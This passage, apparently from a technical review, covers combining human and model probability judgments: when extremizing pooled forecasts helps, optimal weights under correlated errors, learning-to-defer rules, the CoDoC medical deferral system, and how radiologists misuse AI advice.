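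Extremizing did little for teams of superforecasters. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) takes this finding from a book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner and attributes it to shared information. Team members sent each other news articles and explained their reasoning, so each person's probability already included much of what the others knew. By the same logic, a pool of experts who have all read the same sources should need less extremizing than a pool of novices who each know something different.

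### Three answers from the same two forecasts

Nobody can work out the right factor from the forecasts alone. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) demonstrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Each correctly gives a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. The pooled probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips, because a fair coin gives two heads only a quarter of the time.

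Separate evidence doesn't always justify going all the way to 4/5. Suppose instead that a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and two forecasters estimate the probability that its next flip will be heads. Each has seen one head, on different flips, so each again says 2/3. The right pooled probability is now 3/4, which matches a formula that Lichtendahl and colleagues give for such cases.

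The difference comes from correlation that remains once the outcome is fixed. If the next flip is heads, the chance that both earlier flips were heads is 1/2, and if it is tails, the chance is 1/6. The ratio of 3 gives a probability of 3/4. If the earlier flips were independent given the outcome, the chances would be 4/9 and 1/9, with a ratio of 4. They are correlated because a coin that favours heads makes both earlier flips likely to be heads, whatever the next one is. The correlation is 0.25, so the two-judge rule gives a factor of 2/1.25, or 1.6, which is very close to the exact value.

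| What the two forecasters saw | Exact factor | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same flip | 1 | 2/3 |
| Different flips of a coin with unknown bias | 1.58 | 3/4 |
| Different flips of a coin that is either fair or two-headed | 2 | 4/5 |

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar generalize their example into a *partial-information model*. It treats evidence as many tiny particles, some for the event and some against, and the event happens if the particles for it outweigh those against. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the particles. A referendum works roughly like this, with ballots as the particles. Suppose two forecasters each know the net count from 30% of the ballots, and each puts the chance of a "yes" at 70%. If they know the same ballots, the pooled probability is 70%. If they share half of their ballots, it is 77%, and if they share none, it is 92%.

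That last figure is higher than the 84% from multiplying the odds, so even the rule for independent judges gives too low a probability. This is because the two counts are negatively correlated once the outcome is fixed. Among referendums that end in a "yes", for example, a weak count in one batch makes a strong count in the other more likely, because the total has to be positive. The correct factor is 2.8.

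When the reviewer and the model use different sources, their errors can be positively correlated, uncorrelated or negatively correlated, depending on how the sources relate to the truth. Knowing that the sources differ is therefore not enough to set the factor. The error correlations measured on people and machines are all positive, which makes factors above 2 implausible for a pair like the fact-checkers.

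### When the average is already too extreme

Shared evidence can make even a plain average too confident. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely. Each then sees the records of two earlier borrowers, one of whom appears in both sets. The first analyst sees two defaults and estimates 75%, while the second sees one and estimates 50%.

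Both of the first analyst's borrowers defaulted, so the shared borrower must have defaulted. That means two of the three borrowers defaulted, and the right answer is 60%. The average is 62.5% because it counts the shared default twice. If the analysts had seen four different borrowers and three had defaulted, the right answer would have been 67%, and extremizing would have been correct.

Like the calibration slope, the extremizing factor should apply to the distance from the base rate rather than from 50%:

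log-odds(pooled) = c + d × (average log-odds − c),

where c is the log-odds of the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. If two judges there both say 30% and the right factor is 1.33, the pool is 40%. Measured from 50%, it would be 24%, which treats two signs of rain as a reason to expect less of it.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their approach on about a million mortgages, of which 8.5% ended in default, and 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The judges were three machine-learning models. The best version of their rule extremized the average in about 80% of cases and anti-extremized it in the rest. They measured accuracy with the log score, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. On the mortgages, the rule scored 0.2327, compared with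 0.2347 for the simple average and 0.2337 for the best single model.

These gains are small, and the researchers picked one setting of the rule by its score on the test cases. A competing method, Ranjan and Gneiting's beta transformation, has no separate term for the base rate. It scored worse than an untransformed weighted average on both the mortgages (0.2359 against 0.2330) and the cars (0.2953 against 0.2932). Extremizing can therefore worsen the score even when the average is known to be underconfident.

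### Where to get the factor

On past questions, some extremizing factor other than 1 will almost always improve the score. That improvement is weak evidence that the factor will help on future questions, especially if the researcher tried several factors and several ways of averaging. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar criticize earlier extremizing methods for starting from an average that doesn't fit how people forecast, correcting it ad hoc, and risking overfitting.

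A factor can also go out of date. Suppose a developer fits a factor of 1.5 while reviewers work separately, and the reviewers later start sharing notes. An average of 80% might now be right without adjustment, but the old factor would raise it to 89%. Over many such claims, this would worsen the average Brier score from 0.160 to 0.168.

One way to avoid fitting the factor is to derive it from theory. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for the factor that does best in the worst case, where an adversary chooses what each expert knows. The only restriction on the adversary is, roughly, that another expert's information must help less the more one already knows. The best factor, applied to the distance from the base rate, is about 1.73 for a large group and 1.29 for two experts.

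The restriction excludes cases like the earlier two-bridge example, where each judge's information is useless without the other's. Also, the theory concerns estimates of quantities, such as prices, rather than probabilities.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) nevertheless applied the theoretical factor to log-odds and tested it on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In the results below, recent forecasts are given more weight.

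| Way of pooling | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 |
| Average log-odds | 0.116 |
| Average log-odds with a fitted factor of 1.55 | 0.111 |
| Theoretical factor, measured from 50% | 0.111 |
| Theoretical factor, measured from the base rate of 36% | 0.106 |

The theoretical factor did as well as one Sevilla had chosen to fit these same questions, so overfitting is a less likely explanation for the benefit. Measuring from the base rate helped further, but that rate, 36%, came from the questions' outcomes, which nobody knew in advance. Sevilla found some evidence that the rate had been fairly stable over time, and recommended using a base rate only where it is stable.

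Extremizing lowered the Brier score of the average log-odds by about 4%. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered it more, from 0.130 to 0.116. The modest gain from extremizing is consistent with the project's 60% advantage coming mostly from other parts of its algorithm, although the two comparisons involve different forecasters and questions.

Neyman was more cautious about this use of the theory. After reading a draft, he told Sevilla that it isn't clear what the base rate means for one-off events, and that the factor should ultimately come from data. One of the paper's authors commented under Sevilla's post that 1.73 is only a worst-case value, and suspected that a good rule would extremize less when forecasts are close together, because that suggests the forecasters have the same information.

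### From a crowd to one reviewer and one model

The argument for the two-judge weights extends to any number of equally informative, calibrated judges. Let each judge's log-odds have a standard deviation of s among claims with the same true answer, with a correlation of r between any two judges. Among false claims, the average of n judges' log-odds has a mean of s²/2, the same as for a single judge, but its variance shrinks to s²(1 + (n−1)r)/n. As before, each unit of log-odds is worth twice the mean divided by the variance, so the factor is

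d = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

| Correlation r | 2 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 3.08 | 3.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

A hundred judges with a correlation of 0.5 need a factor of 1.98. Applied to the reviewer and the model, this factor would raise the bridge claim from 67% to 80%, the answer for judges whose errors are unrelated. Borrowing from the crowd would undo the whole allowance for shared error. (At the same correlation, the factor never exceeds 2 even for a million judges, because what they share doesn't average out.)

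Lichtendahl and colleagues derive a weight of the same form for equal experts, but their formula transforms the probabilities differently, and their correlation is between the experts' information over all cases, not with the truth held fixed. For two judges who are each right on 75% of claims and make errors independently, the correlation over all claims is 0.31. Using it in the formula above would give a factor of 1.52 instead of the correct 2.

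The studies of image classification and AI oversight suggest correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between people and machines, which imply factors between 1.25 and 1.43. This range includes the worst-case value of 1.29. The pooled figure for the bridge barely changes across the range, so a developer without joint data loses little by choosing any factor within it for two judges of similar accuracy.

A factor fitted to a small sample could easily be worse. If both judges are right on 75% of claims and r is 0.5, fitting d to 100 labelled claims gives a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.9, which is too wide to show whether to extremize or anti-extremize. With 400 claims, the interval narrows to about 1.1 to 1.6.

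The distance between the two judges' answers can also be used to estimate how correlated their errors are, with no labels beyond those used to calibrate each judge. Suppose both are calibrated and equally accurate, and their log-odds are jointly normal given the truth, each with standard deviation s and with correlation r. The difference between their log-odds then has a variance of 2s²(1−r) for true and false claims alike. Judges who are right on 75% of claims have an s of 1.35. For them, a standard deviation of 1.9 in the difference implies a correlation of 0, 1.35 implies 0.5, and 0.95 implies 0.75. This agrees with the suspicion that closer forecasts call for less extremizing, though it applies to the typical gap over many claims and not to a single case of agreement.

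All these factors apply to corrected probabilities. If the judges are overconfident, with a calibration slope b below 1, the net factor for their stated log-odds is b × n/(1 + (n−1)r). If the model were as overconfident as the reviewer, both with a slope of 0.39, and r were 0.5, the net factor would be 0.39 × 1.33, or about 0.5. The stated 80% and 70%, which average 75%, would then pool to 64%.

Extremizing the stated probabilities of two judges with a correlation of 0.5 makes sense only if their slope is above 0.75. For a very large crowd with the same correlation, a slope above 0.5 is enough. So the Good Judgment Project could rightly extremize the forecasts of mildly overconfident volunteers, while a developer combining one reviewer and one model that are equally overconfident might have to make their probabilities less extreme.

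When only one judge is overconfident, no single factor works for all claims. On the bridge, the reviewer's stated 80% and the model's calibrated 70% average to 75% in log-odds, but the correct pool is 72%, which requires a factor of 0.82. On another claim, the reviewer might say 60% and the model 90%, which average to 79%, but the correct pool is 83%, which requires a factor of 1.21. The average needs anti-extremizing when the overconfident reviewer is surer and extremizing when the calibrated model is surer. If the reviewer's overconfidence is corrected before averaging, a factor of 1.33 works for both claims.

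A single extremizing factor also fails for mixed groups. Suppose a developer pools ten reviewers with one model, all equally accurate and calibrated. The correlation is 0.7 between any two reviewers and 0.4 between a reviewer and the model, close to what Steyvers and colleagues estimated for people and image networks. The best weights are then 0.105 for each reviewer and 0.58 for the model. The model gets more than five times the weight of any one reviewer, despite being no more accurate, because the reviewers largely repeat one another. Averaging all eleven equally and extremizing the result would give the model's less redundant evidence no more weight than any one reviewer's.

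## Deciding when the human should decide instead

Pooling took up the reviewer's time on the bridge claim but moved the model's 70% confidence by only two points. With deferral, the developer has to decide in advance whether a claim is worth that time, based on the reviewer's record on similar claims.

### The optimal rule

Count every wrong verdict as a loss of 1. Let m be the model's calibrated probability for the answer it prefers on a particular case, h the human's chance of being right on cases like it, and c the cost of asking, in the same units. If the model keeps the case, the expected loss is 1 − m. If the human takes it, the expected loss is 1 − h + c. Deferring is therefore better when

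h − m > c.

The choice on one claim doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower loss on each claim minimizes the total. Mozannar and Sontag prove this for the case where asking the human adds no loss, and *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) includes a fixed penalty for asking.

c is the cost of a human judgment divided by the cost of a wrong verdict. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and checks 25 claims an hour costs $1.20 per claim. If a wrong verdict costs $40, c is 0.03, and the reviewer should get the bridge claim only if they are right on more than 73% of claims like it.

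Some mistakes may also be worse than others. Suppose accepting a false claim has a loss of 5 and striking a true one has a loss of 1. If q is the model's probability that the claim is false, accepting it has an expected loss of 5q and striking it has an expected loss of 1 − q. The model's better verdict is the one with the smaller loss. A reviewer who is right on 75% of both false and true claims has an expected loss of 0.25 × 5q + 0.25 × (1 − q), or 0.25 + q. If asking adds no loss, the reviewer should get the claims for which q is between about 6% and 38%, instead of the 25% to 75% range that equal losses would give. So a claim that the model considers 90% likely to be true now goes to the reviewer, and the system strikes the bridge claim without asking anyone.

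The reviewer may not have time for every claim worth deferring. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that the best policy under such a limit is still to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. In practice, the developer ranks the claims by h − m and defers from the top until the reviewer's hours run out. This treats the day's claims as one batch. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) points out that earlier deferral research neglected limited human capacity, a limit that matters when claims arrive in bursts and have to wait.

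### Why the reviewer's average is the wrong figure

The rule needs h for the case at hand rather than the reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose 1,000 claims fall into four kinds and, as before, the model is right on 82% of them overall and the reviewer on 75%. Suppose also that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on each kind.

| Kind of claim | Number | Model right | Reviewer right | h − m |
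|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from reference works | 500 | 96% | 78% | −18 points |
| Local history | 100 | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| Quotations | 200 | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Medicine | 200 | 65% | 60% | −5 points |

If there is no penalty for asking the reviewer, the optimal rule sends them the claims about local history and the quotations, and the system gets 850 claims right. A rule that uses the reviewer's average accuracy of 75% also sends the medical claims, because the model is only 65% confident about them. That takes eight more hours of work and lowers the total to 840.

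Using the average makes results worse when only eight hours are available, enough for 200 claims. The medical claims appear to need human review most, because the human average of 75% exceeds the model's 65% by the widest margin. Sending them to the human leaves 810 claims right, fewer than the 820 the model gets alone. The optimal rule instead sends local history and half of the quotations, which takes the same eight hours and leaves 845 right.

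*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced the term "learning to defer", gives the example of a model that detects unpigmented melanomas poorly and passes them to a doctor who detects them even less well. The model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty. Shared error makes this pattern likely, because cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for the reviewer too. Suppose the model's and reviewer's log-odds are jointly normal given the truth, as in the derivation of the pooling weights, with a correlation of 0.5. A reviewer who is right on 75% of all claims is then right on only 62% of those where the model is 65% confident. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would still be 75%.

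### From confidence thresholds to learned rules

The simplest rule, known as *Chow's rule*, defers whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold. It comes from work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Madras and colleagues show that declining to answer is a special case of deferral, in which the human's expected loss is the same for every input. For a true-or-false claim, the rule sets two cut-offs on the model's probability, such as 25% and 75%, and the human decides everything in between. Jain and colleagues improved fact-checking accuracy by deferring based on the AI rater's confidence. In the table above, however, any threshold that sends the quotations, at 70%, to the human also sends the medical claims, at 65%.

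A better rule compares two corrected confidences. The developer trains a second model to predict how likely the reviewer is to be right, and defers when that estimate exceeds the first model's confidence by more than c. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) calls this approach, without c, a natural baseline. The rule tolerates some inaccuracy because it chooses the wrong judge only when errors in the two estimates outweigh the true gap between the judges, and a wrong choice does little harm when the judges are almost equally good. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, in which the extra loss is at most proportional to the average errors in the two estimates.

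The weakness of the comparison is that the first model is trained as if it had to decide every case. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and an expert who is perfect on the larger one. A classifier that can draw only one straight boundary may fit neither group well if it learns from both, but it could fit the smaller group well if it were trained without the cases the expert will take. Okati and colleagues prove more generally that the best model for full automation is usually not the best once humans take some cases.

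*Learning to defer* therefore trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, to minimize the errors of the whole system. Counting errors directly gives a training algorithm nothing smooth to follow, so researchers use a substitute called a *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag's version treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides 100% among "false", "true" and "defer", and each training claim contributes

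−log p(true answer) − e × log p(defer),

where e is 1 if the expert judged that claim correctly and 0 if not. The network lowers this loss by giving more probability to the correct answer and, on claims the expert got right, to "defer".

Suppose 70% of claims like the one about the bridge are false, and the expert is right on 75% of them. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities for "false", "true" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.70 to 0.30 to 0.75, or 40%, 17% and 43%. "Defer" has the highest probability, so the claim goes to the expert, as the optimal rule requires. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the option with the highest probability always matches the optimal rule when the loss is at its minimum. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach that minimum.

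The network's output also implies an estimate of the expert's accuracy, p(defer)/(1 − p(defer)), which here is 0.43/0.57, or 75%. But the network can give "defer" more than half of the probability, and the implied accuracy then exceeds 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happened on 39.4% of test images in a simulation with small photographs. Capping these values at 100% still left a calibration error of 7.58%. Their fix gives every answer, including "defer", its own yes-or-no output, so the "defer" output directly estimates the expert's chance of being right. This reduced the calibration error to 3.01%, with no loss of accuracy. A developer needs a valid probability to subtract a cost of asking the expert or to rank claims for a limited budget.

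Narasimhan and colleagues show that including c, the penalty for asking the expert, in either of these losses makes the classifier itself worse, because the loss then slightly rewards wrong answers. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, c is 0.1, and the right answer is certain but the expert misses it. One form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss is then lowest when the network gives the right answer a probability of 10% and each wrong answer 0.9%, a gap that is hard to learn from limited data. With two answers the figures would be 92% and 8%, so the problem is smaller for fact-checkers. The remedy is to train with c set to zero and add it afterwards, when comparing the classifier with the expert.

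Many developers can't retrain the main model because they buy it from someone else. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) addresses this by adding a deferral rule to a fixed classifier. Joint training also helps less if the model is large enough to handle easy and hard cases equally well.

### Rules that need few human judgments

All of these methods except a bare threshold need past cases that the human has judged. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, reduce the number needed in three steps. They first train a network on the true labels to extract useful features, then use those features and a few of the expert's judgments to learn where the expert tends to be right. Finally, they generate artificial expert judgments for the remaining cases and train an ordinary deferral method on the result. With real radiologists'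 readings of chest X-rays, six judgments per class gave about 99% of the accuracy obtained with a full set. So few judgments can't reveal rare weaknesses, so the method depends on the expert's strengths being predictable from features the network has already learned.

*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a way to defer without training a deferral model. The method uses *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. It uses a sample of labelled cases to set how large the sets must be to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The model decides if the set holds one answer, and if it holds several, the case goes to the expert who has been best at telling those answers apart. On two image datasets, at the settings that gave the highest accuracy, the method was more accurate than both the model and the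 best expert by up to about one percentage point.

This method helps when there are several experts to choose from. With one reviewer and two possible answers, the set contains both answers when the model is unsure. The method is then equivalent to a confidence threshold, and would send the reviewer the medical claims.

Whatever the method, the reviewer's accuracy can change after the developer fits the rule. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the optimal rule keeps the same form but must use the reviewer's accuracy at the time of the decision. If the reviewer in the table tires and their accuracy on quotations falls to 68%, the model should start deciding those cases itself.

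### How much detail the rule needs

A deferral rule can be calibrated and still send cases to the wrong judge. Suppose the rule uses only the model's confidence. Among the 300 claims at 70% confidence, the reviewer is right on 80% on average, so an estimate of 80% is calibrated for that group. If each review counts as a loss of 0.08 right verdicts, the rule sends all 300, because the reviewer's average advantage of 10 points exceeds that loss. But the advantage is 20 points for local history and only 5 for quotations. Sending all 300 gains 30 right verdicts and loses the equivalent of 24, for a net gain of 6. Sending only the local history claims would have a net gain of 12.

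Nalisnick and colleagues give an exact condition for this when consulting the human carries no penalty. A calibrated rule minimizes the system's errors if and only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the human is more likely to be right from those where the model is. For each case, the rule requires only whether the human's accuracy is above or below the model's confidence, not the exact accuracy. They also recommend including the model's output among the rule's inputs, which most implementations don't do. In the table, that output alone separates the medical claims from the quotations.

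The condition gets harder to meet as the human becomes more expert. If the reviewer's accuracy varies with fine details of a claim, the rule has to detect those details too. In the extreme, the rule would need to encode so much of the reviewer's knowledge that it could be used to judge the claims directly.

A reviewer's private information limits how well a deferral rule can perform, however much the rule is trained. Suppose the reviewer's 60% accuracy on medical claims is an average. On a quarter of the claims, the reviewer knows the study in question and is right 90% of the time. On the rest, the reviewer guesses and is right half the time. Someone who knew which claims fell in that quarter would give them to the reviewer and leave the rest to the model, for an accuracy of 71%. But if nothing in the claim's text or the model's output shows which studies the reviewer knows, the rule can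 only compare the reviewer's 60% average with the model's 65%, so it leaves every claim to the model and accuracy stays at 65%.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss disappears only if the private information never changes which judge is better. The result is awkward because private information is the main reason a person can beat a very good model. Giving the rule this information would remove the loss, but then the model could use it too. They suggest collecting it only for cases near the boundary between deferring and not deferring. For the medical claims, the developer could ask the reviewer to mark familiar studies in a list, which takes much less time than checking the claims.

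### CoDoC and medical screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), an early medical system of this kind, at Google and DeepMind and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). CoDoC leaves the manufacturer's diagnostic AI unchanged and receives only the AI's confidence score for each image.

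CoDoC learns its deferral rule from past cases that record the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the clinicians or the AI would do better, given how the hospital weighs missed disease against false alarms. It defers at the scores where the clinicians have the advantage. Because few screening patients are ill, the raw estimates are noisy, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. When the researchers compared this method with a direct search for the best cut-offs, the two did almost equally well with plenty of data, and CoDoC did better when data was scarce.

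The largest test in the CoDoC study used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine every image and a third may settle disagreements. If CoDoC had chosen which cases to pass to these readers, recalls for further tests would have fallen from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, with the same cancer detection rate. Human readings would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

Tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh gave a more mixed result. All five commercial AI systems did better than the radiologists overall, yet deferring some cases to those radiologists still improved three of the systems, reducing false alarms by 5–15% without a significant loss of sensitivity. To find out whether a better rule could have helped the other two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted them to the test cases. Even then, the combination barely beat the AI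 alone, so no rule based on those scores could have helped much. A developer can run the same check before building a deferral system. If the best rule fitted to the test data gains nothing, the score doesn't show where the human is better, though other features of the case still might.

All of these results come from old records. Nobody observed how clinicians behave when they receive only the cases an AI defers to them, and their accuracy could rise or fall.

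A later study, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), used a similar decision model for liver scarring and reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74–92%. The radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the model was better at recognizing early scarring, a visible difference that a deferral rule can use.

In breast screening, the evidence now favours a more cautious role for AI than in CoDoC's simulation in England, where about two thirds of the mammograms would have had no human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports randomised evidence that AI substantially reduces workload while maintaining or increasing cancer detection. It supports AI as a second reader that each programme validates locally, but finds no adequate evidence for replacing the radiologist.

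*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a 2026 study of eye photographs, tested a different division of labour, in which an AI and a human both read the images and arbitration settles disagreements. This also required less human reading than using two human readers, with comparable accuracy in some settings. It saves less work than letting the AI decide alone, but something only the first human notices can affect whether anyone looks again.

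### Deferring and pooling on the same claims

Pooling can change a probability without changing any verdict. Suppose that on every medical claim the model has a 65% chance of being right and the reviewer a 60% chance, and that their errors are independent. They agree on 53% of the claims, and multiplying the odds gives their shared answer a 74% chance of being right. When they disagree, the model's answer is still more likely to be right, with a probability of 55%. The pooled verdict therefore always matches the model's, and accuracy stays at 65%, the same as under deferral, which leaves all of these claims with the model.

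The better probabilities lower the Brier score from 0.228 to 0.219, but the verdicts on a two-way choice can improve only if the judges' confidence varies from case to case. If the reviewer reports 90% confidence on the studies they know and 50% on the rest, pooling follows the reviewer on the first group and the model on the second, which reaches the full 71% that deferral couldn't.

When there are more than two possible answers, pooling can help even if neither judge's confidence ever varies. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely diagnoses. The model's data narrow them down to two, and the doctor's conversation with the patient narrows them down to another two, with only one diagnosis in both pairs. The model and the doctor are each right half the time on their own, so the usual kind of deferral rule, which picks one of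 them to decide, can't do better than 50%. Combining their evidence gives the right diagnosis every time.

In a more typical case, the advantage of pooling over deferral depends heavily on how much error the reviewer and model share. The table below assumes a reviewer who is right on 75% of claims, a model that is right on 82%, and jointly normal log-odds. Both are calibrated, consulting the reviewer carries no penalty, and the deferral rule uses only the model's confidence.

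| Arrangement | Right if errors are unrelated | Right if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Defer where the reviewer is more likely to be right | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Pool on those claims only | 86.4% | 82.7% |
| Pool on every claim | 87.2% | 82.9% |

When errors are unrelated, the reviewer is the better judge wherever the model's confidence is below 75%. That is 31% of claims, or about 12 hours of work per 1,000 claims. Pooling on every claim takes 28 more hours than deferral and gets 15 more claims right. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer is better only where the model's confidence is below about 61%, which is 13% of claims and five hours of work. Pooling on every claim then takes 35 more hours than deferral and gets three more claims right. It also needs the right weights, because multiplying the odds as if the errors were unrelated gets 82.5%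 of claims right, slightly less than deferral.

Deferral therefore suits a developer who has few human hours and whose judges share many errors, provided the developer can tell in advance where the human is strong, for instance from the topic. It also works with reviewers who give only a verdict. Pooling human and model judgments on every case makes sense when avoiding mistakes matters more than saving human time, or when someone has to read every case anyway. Pooling helps most when the human has information the model lacks and is more confident in those cases.

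It is often best to combine the model's probability with the reviewer's only on cases sent to the reviewer. Once the reviewer has given a probability, this takes no more of their time, and with the right weights it can't lower expected accuracy. Letting the reviewer decide alone is still reasonable if the developer has too few jointly labelled cases to estimate those weights, or if one person must be answerable for the verdict.

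Pooling also changes which cases the developer should send to the human. Pugnana and colleagues prove that, with a limited budget, the developer should rank cases by how much the human's input is expected to improve the combined answer, whether or not the human is better than the model. Under plain deferral, the model keeps the medical claims, where the reviewer is usually the weaker judge, and the reviewer spends their spare hours on quotations, for a gain of 5 points. But if the reviewer's confidence shows which studies they know, pooling gains about 6 points on the medical claims. The spare hours should then go to those claims, unless pooling also helps with quotations.

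## What the human should see before judging

When the deferral rule sends the bridge claim to the reviewer, the developer has to decide what the reviewer sees. The reviewer could see the claim alone, or also the model's 70% confidence, its reasoning or the web pages it found. This extra information may improve the reviewer's judgment. But a reviewer who has seen the model's answer no longer gives an independent opinion, so weights fitted to independent opinions don't apply.

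### Why the old weights stop working

In the earlier case of two equally accurate judges, the correlation was 0.5 and each judge had a weight of 0.67. The reviewer, working alone, gave the claim a 37% chance of being false and the model gave it 70%, so the correct pooled probability was 55%.

Now suppose the reviewer sees the model's 70% first and moves halfway towards it in log-odds, to 54%. Pooling this 54% with the model's estimate at the old weights gives 66%, because the model's estimate now counts twice.

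If the reviewer does this on every claim, the correlation between the two judges' errors rises from 0.5 to 0.87. The reviewer's number then already includes the model's information, so the right weights become 1.33 for the reviewer and zero for the model, which gives 55% again. A reviewer who moved only a quarter of the way would need different weights, and real reviewers move by different amounts on different claims. The developer therefore has to fit the weights to judgments reviewers made with the same information on the screen.

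### When advice makes a person worse

Advice can't harm someone who uses it perfectly, because that person would ignore it whenever it was useless. For everyone else, Amin and colleagues prove an identity that holds for squared error and similar scores:

gain from advice = value of its new information − penalty for misusing it.

The first term is the improvement a perfect user would get from the advice, given what they already know. The second is the average distance between the person's conclusion and the perfect user's.

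On the original bridge claim, the reviewer's corrected 63% and the model's 70% should combine to 72% at a correlation of 0.5. A reviewer who treats the model's figure as independent evidence, a mistake called *correlation neglect*, will arrive at 80% instead. Because 72% is about midway between 63% and 80%, overshooting loses roughly as much as the advice could have gained.

Amin and colleagues work out its effects for estimates of a quantity, such as a price. They assume that the person knows how precise each source is and ignores only the overlap. As before, τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the human's and the machine's evidence, and λ is the overlap coefficient. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows at the start, the assisted human's average squared error is

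1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error the person would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. Comparing this total with the error of each judge alone shows three patterns. In the figures below, τ₀ and τ_H are both 1.

If the overlap is below 0.5, advice always helps the human, however weak the machine is, but a strong enough machine still does better alone. With an overlap of 0.45, the machine does better alone once its precision exceeds about 1.55.

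When the overlap λ is between 0.5 and 0.75, advice from a weak machine makes the human less accurate. The advice starts to help when the machine's precision τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.68 for an overlap of 0.67. Above a precision of about 1.10, the machine does better alone. The table shows one case from each of these three ranges. The unaided human's error is 0.500 throughout.

| Machine's precision | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse | Error of human with advice | Error of machine alone |
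|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.511 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.488 | 0.526 |
| 1.3 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.463 | 0.435 |

If the overlap is above 0.75, the assisted human is never the best choice. The human should decide alone until the machine becomes more precise, after which the machine should decide alone. The upper cut-off is 0.75 here, but in general it is ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which rises with the human's expertise.

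Amin and colleagues conclude that the machine alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving and people keep misusing its advice. The second condition matters because, in the last row of the table, someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would have an error of 0.427, slightly lower than the machine's 0.435.

### What radiologists did with a probability

The main evidence that experts make this mistake comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a 2023 working paper. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and gave a probability for each possible finding. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI system called CheXpert, or both. CheXpert had been trained on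 X-rays alone. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these findings have no definitive test.

The experiment had three designs. In the first, each radiologist read different patients in each condition. In the second, they read the same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. In the third, they read fifty patients without AI help and then again with it. The last two designs show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when they see the AI's probability.

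CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its probabilities moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect of AI help was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. With AI help, radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did worse with AI help when they had already been confident, on their own, that a finding was absent.

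To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source in log-odds. Radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26, so they underweighted the AI. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone can't make a decision worse, because the person still moves in the right direction, only not far enough, but neglecting the dependence can, because it may move them in the wrong direction.

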